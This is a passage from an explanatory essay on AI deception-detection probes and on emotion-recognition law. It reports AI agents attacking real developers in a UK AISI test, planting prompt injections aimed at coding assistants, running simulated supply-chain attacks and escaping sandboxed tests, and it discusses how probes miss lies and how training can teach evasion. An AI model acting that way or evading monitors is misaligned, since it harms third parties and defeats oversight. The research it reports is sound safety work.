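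But when Luikham trained a classifier to tell fabrication from omission, using cases where the model had been instructed to deceive, it correctly identified only 16% of unprompted fabrications and 39% of omissions. The study also tested only one model. Another language model classified replies as deceptive by comparing them with the scenario's facts. Its classifications matched a human rater's 82% to 85% of the time, but both judged whether a reply was misleading, which doesn't establish that the model was trying to mislead.

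### A probe that detects disobedience

Von Klinski and colleagues investigated what lie-detection probes might be detecting instead of lies. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them given while the model was playing a person with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the earlier probes they tested separated true from false answers well, with scores of 0.86 to 0.94 on the Llama model. But all the false answers came after an instruction to play a character, and none of the true ones did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction.

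The researchers then placed both the true and the false answers after the same instruction. One version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44, and the "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33. A probe whose training data paired true and false replies to the same prompt fell only from 0.91 to 0.90.

Another of their tests suggests a reason. They asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and compared "(13)", which is correct but has the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction. All but one of the earlier probes usually rated the obedient wrong answer as more truthful, and the exception tended to give reversed results. Developers normally train models to be both honest and obedient, so a probe can easily confuse the two. This might also explain the strange result for hazardous knowledge. A model that denies knowing how to make a weapon is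 probably doing what its safety training encouraged, so a probe that detects disobedience would rate the denial as honest.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included instructions to give wrong answers. It scored 0.98 on the characters under either arrangement. But they designed it to avoid the confusions they tested for, and they expect others remain. They also count a role-played falsehood as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Someone looking for intent to deceive would not want a detector to flag an actor's lines, so some of what they count as failures of the older probes depends on this definition.

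*AgentDecept* (2026) raises a different doubt about what probes detect. It tests probes on records of Google's Gemini models doing tasks, but the activations come from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the records afterwards. The probe for falsified work ranked deceptive records above honest ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98. It had no access to Gemini's activations, so it could not have detected Gemini's internal state. It detected how another model represents a record of deception, much as emotion software predicts how raters will judge a face. Such a probe can be useful, but it wouldn't help with a lie that leaves no trace in the text.

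### Comparisons with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, risks repeating the mistakes of 1970s research that taught sign language to chimpanzees. Researchers then reported that chimpanzees could form simple sentences, but the team that raised a chimpanzee called Nim reviewed its own recordings and concluded that he had mostly been imitating his teachers. According to the paper, the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing.

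The comparison fits much of the evidence above. The secret service agent's lie to the president is an anecdote, and the stage directions make it less impressive. Smith and colleagues found that when one model, Gemma, named the wrong virus mutation to a user who threatened to build a weapon, it often added that its wrong answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan. In those cases Gemma wasn't trying to deceive the user, although the wrong answer alone would look like deception.

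One reply is that better experiments can answer these criticisms. Smith and colleagues criticize existing tests but note that researchers can identify strategic deception in intelligent animals, and they think this should be possible in AI systems too. Summerfield and colleagues also want more rigorous research.

A second reply is that little depended on whether Nim understood grammar, whereas an AI agent that conceals its actions can do damage even if nobody can agree on whether it has beliefs. Cooney and colleagues similarly say that a detector could help auditors by finding misbehaviour in general, even if it doesn't specifically find lies. This reply justifies watching what AI agents do, but not claiming that a particular agent knew what it was doing, which requires the kind of evidence that the ape researchers lacked.

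### How replaying an attack could test an explanation

An incident in Britain shows how researchers could look for that evidence. *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a July 2026 test of AI agents' hacking abilities. The agents had internet access, and some safety filters were switched off. During the test, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers. Agents had taken action against real people and organisations. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, targeted real software developers. It also planted hidden instructions meant to hijack any AI coding assistant that reviewed the changes it proposed.

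The agent's written reasoning gave conflicting evidence about the obvious excuse for its actions, that it thought everything was part of a test. According to iTnews, the agent reasoned that the code-sharing website GitHub was "genuinely real" but apparently decided that the developers it was targeting belonged to the test. AISI said at first that it could not be certain how far the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario", as quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*.

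In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned "supply-chain attack", meaning an attack on software that other programs depend on. Researchers could test the excuse that the model attacked only because it thought the developers were part of the exercise. They could replay the scenario and change only one thing, telling the model that the developers are real people with no connection to the test. Attacks should then become less common if the excuse is true, so it would look weak if they stayed as common as before.

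Such a replay would be more informative than rereading the original transcript because it would test a prediction. It still might not settle the question, since the model could treat the new information as part of the test, just as it might treat any prompt as fiction.

AISI has also studied such attacks in simulations, which cannot harm anyone outside the test. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently in real work, so researchers need scenarios that the model cannot easily distinguish from real work.

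### What researchers can do with a model but not a person

Researchers can ask an AI model the same question a hundred times, each time with no memory of the last, then change one sentence of the question and repeat the test. This lets them measure how often the model lies under each condition rather than rely on a single answer. A border force cannot repeat a traveller's interview in this way.

Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity. Luikham calculated the difference between a model's average activations in honest and deceptive cases, and used it to push the model towards honesty as it wrote. Among the unprompted replies that had contained fabrications, 86% to 97% became honest, depending on which cases were used to calculate the difference. Pushing in random directions changed only 35%. The study used few scenarios, but it tested cause and effect in a way that no polygraph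 examiner could. It also gives people who build probes a reason for caution, because the activations that worked best for changing the model's behaviour came from just before the reply, where a probe could hardly detect unprompted deception.

Developers also have records of how they trained a model and what it has done, so they can check its past behaviour more thoroughly than any employer could check an employee's. After discovering that Claude had reached the internet during four supposedly isolated security tests, Anthropic scanned its records for similar cases. A first search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed, and the company found no other incidents as severe.

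Most people would not accept an employer reading their internal states, even if it could. Prégent defends a right to emotional privacy, which protects a person's ability to control what others know about their feelings. No one has established that current models have an interest of this kind. If a probe wrongly reports deception in a model, no one is humiliated or loses their job. But users' privacy still matters, because people may have to read their conversations to check a flag.

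In some ways, models are harder to understand than people or animals. A researcher who studies a hungry dog knows roughly what it wants and can infer its beliefs from what it does. Smith and colleagues point out that a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and that a change in the prompt can alter either. Many models also only produce text, so researchers can't catch them acting against what they say. When AI agents write code or send messages, researchers have more actions to compare with what the agents say.

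### False reassurance and false alarms

A company could use a deception detector to support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model has a hidden goal". Suppose the company starts with a 10% chance. It asks the model about hidden goals and runs a detector that catches 40% of lies and flags 10% of honest denials, which is about as good as the "did you lie?" probe was on trained models. If the detector raises no alarm, the chance of a hidden goal is

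$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.60}{0.10 \times 0.60 + 0.90 \times 0.90} \approx 0.07$$

The result lowers the estimate only from 10% to 7%. Asking a hundred more questions might not help much, because a probe that cannot recognise one kind of lie will probably keep missing it. If the company's managers treated the result as proof of honesty, they might skip other checks and release a dangerous model. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

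False alarms become the larger problem when a company monitors ordinary use. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, a million replies would include 1,000 deceptive ones. The corrected Goldowsky-Dill probe would catch 732 of these and also flag 9,990 honest replies, assuming it worked as well as in its original tests, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. A company could run a slower check on each flagged reply, which costs money but does less harm than suspending an employee who failed a polygraph. But if most alarms are false, the staff who review them may stop paying attention.

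Reducing false alarms can mean missing many more lies. In *AgentDecept*, the probe for falsified work caught 57% of deceptive records when its threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of ordinary steps, but only 19% when the limit was 1%. Even at the stricter limit, the probe would flag many honest jobs if each involved dozens of steps.

Missed lies and false alarms both matter more if developers use the detector to train a model. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) examines a method in which a probe sends suspicious answers to a careful evaluator and the rest to a cheaper one. The researchers assumed that the cheaper evaluator would prefer an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time, so each missed lie could teach the model to lie in ways the probe does not catch. At a threshold that caught 99% of lies, undetected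 lies made up 34% of the smallest model's final answers and 14% of the largest model's. But false alarms could rise to impractical levels when the probe was used on data that differed from its training data.

They also tested a simpler version that penalises every answer the probe flags, without checking whether the answer was honest. If the probe had learned to detect disobedience, as many of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested seem to have done, the training could penalise a model for a true answer that its instructions discouraged.

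## Whether the law should turn on validity or on use

Lawmakers have had to decide what to do about emotion recognition while researchers were still arguing about what faces reveal. They can prohibit particular uses, require sellers to prove that a product works, or allow it if whoever uses it informs the people affected and takes certain precautions. These approaches differ on whether a rule would still apply if the technology worked. A rule that exists only because the software makes mistakes would lose its purpose if a vendor fixed them, but a rule against employers reading their workers' feelings would matter more.

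### The EU's ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale or use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The wording of the ban doesn't mention accuracy. A call centre that used the software on its staff would break the law even if it proved the software was right 99% of the time.

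*Recital 44*, a passage in the Act's preamble published by the European Commission, gives two reasons for the ban. The first is weak science, and the recital lists "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" as shortcomings. These correspond to three of the four tests that Barrett and colleagues applied to faces in 2019. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the European Commission's non-binding interpretation of the Act, cites their review. The second reason is the "imbalance of power in the context of work or education", combined with how intrusive the systems are.

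Prégent's criticism that the Act gives no reason to restrict an accurate system is too strong for work and education, because a pupil has little power over a school whether or not its software is accurate. Her criticism is more convincing as a warning about how long the ban will last. If a vendor built an accurate system, it could ask lawmakers to narrow the ban, and the ban's supporters would have to defend it on the imbalance of power alone.

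### Where a smile becomes an emotion

The ban allows some monitoring of workers' faces. According to the European Commission, software that observes a smile is doing emotion recognition only if it also concludes that the person is happy. A broadcaster may therefore count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. But an employer may not use software to infer from frowns that its staff are angry with customers, even if it calls the result an "angry attitude".

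The Commission has drawn this line at the reverse inference from a visible movement to a feeling, the step with the weakest evidence. But the line leaves workers exposed to pressure to act cheerful. A supermarket could count its cashiers' smiles and set a daily quota without claiming to know what they felt. Requiring valid measurements would not help them either, since the count could be accurate.

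It is less clear whether the ban covers intentions, such as an applicant's intent to deceive an interviewer. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that intentions therefore seem to fall outside the ban. The Commission interprets the ban as covering both, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

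The Commission also limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, which include a person's face, voice, posture and way of typing. Software that infers emotion from text alone falls outside it. An employer who inferred anger from the rhythm of a worker's typing would break the ban, but one who inferred it from the words probably would not. (The Commission's own example is milder: software that analyses the tone of an article.)

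This result is strange if the ban is meant to stop employers from discovering what workers feel, because words can reveal more than a face. It makes more sense if the ban is meant to stop inferences from weak evidence, although software that analyses text makes mistakes too. Data protection law still limits what employers can do with workers' messages. Chatbot companies' distress classifiers also fall outside the ban when they rely only on what users write.

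Pain and fatigue are also outside the ban, because the Act treats them as physical states rather than emotions. PainChek and cameras that detect drowsy drivers therefore don't need an exception.

### Customers, crowds and suspects

The same software can be legal or illegal depending on whom it is used on. In the Commission's examples, a call centre may track its callers' anger but not its employees'. A language-learning app may respond to its users' emotions, but a school may not require its pupils to use it. The ban also doesn't stop a supermarket or bank from using cameras to detect a customer who seems about to commit a robbery, provided there are safeguards and the cameras don't track employees.

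A ban that covers only workplaces and schools can miss cases like the robbery example. The American airport officers in the SPOT programme also tried to infer hostile intent from behaviour, and auditors found no good evidence that they could. A customer stopped by a guard because of a false positive may have as little power at that moment as an employee facing a manager. The ban would not normally protect that customer, or the stranger at the railway station whom the software labelled "angry, 87%".

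The Act classes emotion recognition outside work and education as high-risk instead. Developers will have to manage the risks, document the system, make human oversight possible and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The accuracy requirement is the closest the Act comes to demanding proof of validity, but its effect depends heavily on what regulators accept as accuracy. A vendor could report 88% agreement with the labels on posed pictures, which would be very weak evidence that the system can tell whether a shop's customers are angry.

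These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment to the Act that took effect on 27 July gives high-risk uses such as biometrics until 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment did not postpone the duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is analysing them. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Police don't have to give this notice when the law permits them to use the system to detect or investigate crimes.

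A shop that scans its customers' emotions has to tell them, but the Act's accuracy and oversight duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. Customers who see the notice can shop elsewhere, but people at a station or a hospital often cannot go somewhere else.

A notice could also make weak software more intimidating. A sign reading "this shop uses emotion recognition" might affect customers much as the bogus pipeline affected people in experiments. A more useful notice would state what the software's output had been checked against and how often it was wrong, but the Act does not explicitly require those details.

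It is not clear how strictly authorities have enforced the ban. The law firm CMS reports that EU countries were slow to set up the national authorities responsible for the AI Act. Regulators have already acted under older laws. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (roughly €650,000) over software that analysed customers' emotions in recorded phone calls. The AI Act's ban would not normally cover those customers, so data protection law may matter more to them.

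### Why an exception should be safe when the science is weak

If software can't detect what workers feel, using it for medical or safety purposes won't make it more accurate. The exceptions for those purposes therefore need a justification other than accuracy.

The exception for medical uses requires evidence. The European Commission limits therapeutic uses to medical devices with a CE mark, which manufacturers may apply only if a device meets EU requirements, including a clinical evaluation. To use the mark, a manufacturer must make a specific claim that others can check, though the mark does not guarantee that the device works well. The Commission says that the ban still covers software to detect burnout or depression among employees. It also covers general monitoring of stress, even if the employer wants to help.

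Safety uses have no equivalent of the CE mark. The Commission says they must protect life or health, not property, and must be strictly necessary. The employer must consider less intrusive alternatives and may not use the data for anything else. For example, an employer could measure the stress of someone who handles dangerous chemicals, but could not use the readings to judge that person's performance.

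These conditions mostly restrict how the employer uses a reading, rather than requiring the reading to be correct. The necessity requirement could still keep out bad products, because software that can't detect dangerous stress isn't necessary for preventing accidents, but only if someone asks for evidence that the software works. The Commission suggests a written expert opinion as one possible safeguard but doesn't require it in every case.

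In Prégent's example of Marie, the surgeon, a hospital could plausibly argue that her monitor protects patients' lives. The hospital should have to show that the readings predict surgical errors. It should also have to show that a conversation with a colleague wouldn't work as well, and justify displaying the result to the whole operating theatre.

Another possible defence of the exceptions is that a mistake does less harm when the purpose is protective. If a false alarm gives a crane operator an unnecessary ten-minute break, nobody is badly hurt. But a missed alarm could persuade a supervisor that an exhausted or distraught operator is fit to work, so a weak safety device is harmless only if people do not relax their other precautions because of it.

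The Commission would also allow autistic employees to use emotion recognition to help them understand their colleagues. The main beneficiary is then the user rather than an employer. But the software analyses the colleagues' feelings, and the user may act on a wrong label. The exception is easier to defend if the software identifies the visible expression and leaves the user to ask what it means.

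### California's ban

California has also banned emotion recognition at work, through AB 1883, which the governor approved on 30 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), an employer may not use an AI surveillance tool on employees to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect data from their nervous systems. Like the EU's ban, the law would apply even if the tool were perfectly accurate.

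Legislators did not have to settle the scientific dispute to pass AB 1883. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version, calls the targeted practices invasive and "scientifically questionable" but treats the tools' accuracy as an open question. Supporters raised concerns about both validity and use. California's union federation said that software used on call-centre workers might misinterpret cultural differences in expression. The campaign group Oakland Privacy argued that how people feel on a given day is part of "what privacy is made of", an objection that would apply even if the software were accurate for every culture.

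The law is broader than the EU's ban in that its definition of a surveillance tool includes anything that collects employees' communications, so it appears to cover AI that infers anger from emails. It is narrower in that it protects employees but not pupils, and apparently not job applicants, whom the Commission includes in the EU ban.

The safety exception is much looser than the EU's. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill let employers use surveillance tools for safety only if the tools did not use AI to infer emotions. Under the final law, which drops that condition, the ban does not stop an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety". An employer could argue that monitoring workers for anger prevents violence. The clause does not require evidence that the monitoring works, or that a less intrusive method would fail. Courts might still interpret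 the clause narrowly, since a broad reading would defeat much of the ban.

A second exemption covers the development of aircraft and of products or services for defence, national security or space, where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law or contract.

Other late amendments weakened the bill. The legislature removed independent contractors from its coverage, as business groups had asked, and cut a clause that let workers sue for damages. It also dropped an earlier ban on inferring whether workers were taking part in legally protected activity, such as organising a union. As a result, the law does not cover employers that predict who will join a union without inferring anyone's emotions, even though such prediction is one of the misuses for which accuracy matters most. Other labour laws may apply.

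One amendment probably made the law more workable. An earlier version banned tools "capable of" inferring emotions, which could have included almost any modern chatbot. The final version bans using a tool for that purpose, so employers can keep a general-purpose AI system if they don't use it to infer how employees feel.

The penalty is up to $500 for each violation. If each of 10,000 employees counted as one violation, a company could owe $5 million, but the law doesn't specify how to count violations. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law and seek court orders and punitive damages. The final text still lists employees among those who may recover a penalty, so it is unclear how much of their own right to enforce it remains.

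AB 1883 names no start date. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* explains that California laws generally take effect on the following 1 January, so this one should apply from 1 January 2027. It is not yet in force, so there has been no enforcement.

### The UK's warning and Microsoft's withdrawal

The UK has no equivalent ban. In October 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, warned organisations about the risks of emotion analysis. Stephen Bonner, then its deputy commissioner, said that these technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever". He added that the office had not seen any that complied with data protection law.

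The warning emphasised weak science, but the law behind it would still apply if the science improved. Organisations must have a lawful reason to collect personal data, collect no more than they need and treat people fairly. These requirements are hard to meet with a product that doesn't work, and one that works could still fail because it is too intrusive. The disadvantage is uncertainty, since employers must weigh these principles case by case instead of following a clear rule.

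In December 2025, the UK's Home Office opened a consultation on a legal framework for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies, including software that infers emotions or intentions. Such rules could protect people at a railway station, whom the EU's ban doesn't cover, but would not protect workers whose employers monitor their moods.

In June 2022, without waiting for a ban, Microsoft announced that its Azure Face service would stop inferring emotions. It cited privacy, the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are, and doubts about whether the inferences hold across uses, regions and groups of people. Microsoft closed the feature to new customers immediately and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. It kept the capability for some accessibility tools, such as Seeing AI, an app that describes surroundings for blind people.

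The withdrawal applied to shops and police forces as well as employers, so it covered uses that the EU's ban does not. But a company's policy binds only that company, which can also reverse it. Customers who wanted emotion scores could buy them from another seller, such as Amazon.

### What each proposal would miss

Sharma wants regulators to ask first whether a system works, and sees consumer protection law as one way to do this. A company that says its camera detects sincerity has made a factual claim, and a regulator can demand evidence for it without waiting for a law about AI. The US Federal Trade Commission used this power in 2024 against Evolv over its claims about its AI security scanners' ability to detect weapons. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts.

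This approach could remove many of the worst products, including those that are "impossible" in Sharma's sense. It works less well for the people the software assesses, because they are usually not the customers. A school can get out of a contract, but that does not compensate a pupil for a false accusation. A vendor can also avoid making a false claim by promising only to classify expressions and leaving the buyer to infer the feelings. And if a vendor proved that its software could identify disaffected employees, a rule against deceptive claims would not stop it from selling the product.

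US discrimination law has a similar gap. An employer generally has to show that a hiring test is valid only if the test has unequal effects on different groups. If a sincerity score were equally useless for everyone, the employer might never have to show that it was valid.

Prégent would protect people's ability to control what they express, however accurate the software becomes. This deals with the case of the disaffected employees, but it would not be enough for today's products. Prégent would allow an airport to scan the emotions of a traveller who consented, but that traveller could still be wrongly detained. A patient who can't report pain mainly needs the pain score to be right. Regulators would also have to decide which activities depend on people hiding their feelings, and they might disagree about a sales call or a job interview.

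Businesses argue that a blanket ban would stop useful applications. In California, a coalition that included the technology trade group TechNet told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that employers should be able to detect shouting or calls for help, unsafe driving, and inappropriate behaviour towards customers. It accepted that there could be limits on how employers use such tools, including to discipline or dismiss someone.

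Some of these applications don't require emotion recognition. A microphone can detect a shout without inferring fear, and a car can detect late braking without inferring anger. For the others, the argument is strongest if the seller has tested the software for that use, as PainChek's makers did in nursing homes. Listing a use as legitimate doesn't show that the software works for it. Even good evidence wouldn't settle whether an employer should have the information, and an employer could take a tool validated for training and later use it to decide whom to dismiss.

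No single approach deals with all of these cases:

| Case | Ban at work and in education | Proof of validity for each use | Disclosure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak software scores job applicants | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Accurate software identifies disaffected employees | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| Weak software flags a stranger at a station | Allowed | Prohibited | Allowed |
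| A supermarket counts its cashiers' smiles | Allowed | Allowed if the count is accurate | Allowed |

Lawmakers can require proof of validity and also restrict use. When the FDA authorised PainChek, it required evidence and limited who could use the app and on which patients. The exceptions to the workplace bans would also be better if employers who claim a safety purpose had to prove that the software serves it. Outside work and education, requiring proof of validity would protect people from the weakest products, but lawmakers would still need to decide which products to ban even if they are accurate.

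Lawmakers also have to decide what happens while there is no evidence that a tool works. If sellers must provide that evidence first, some patients will wait longer for a useful tool. But if regulators act only after someone shows harm, people who were scored wrongly have to find out that they were scored before they can complain.
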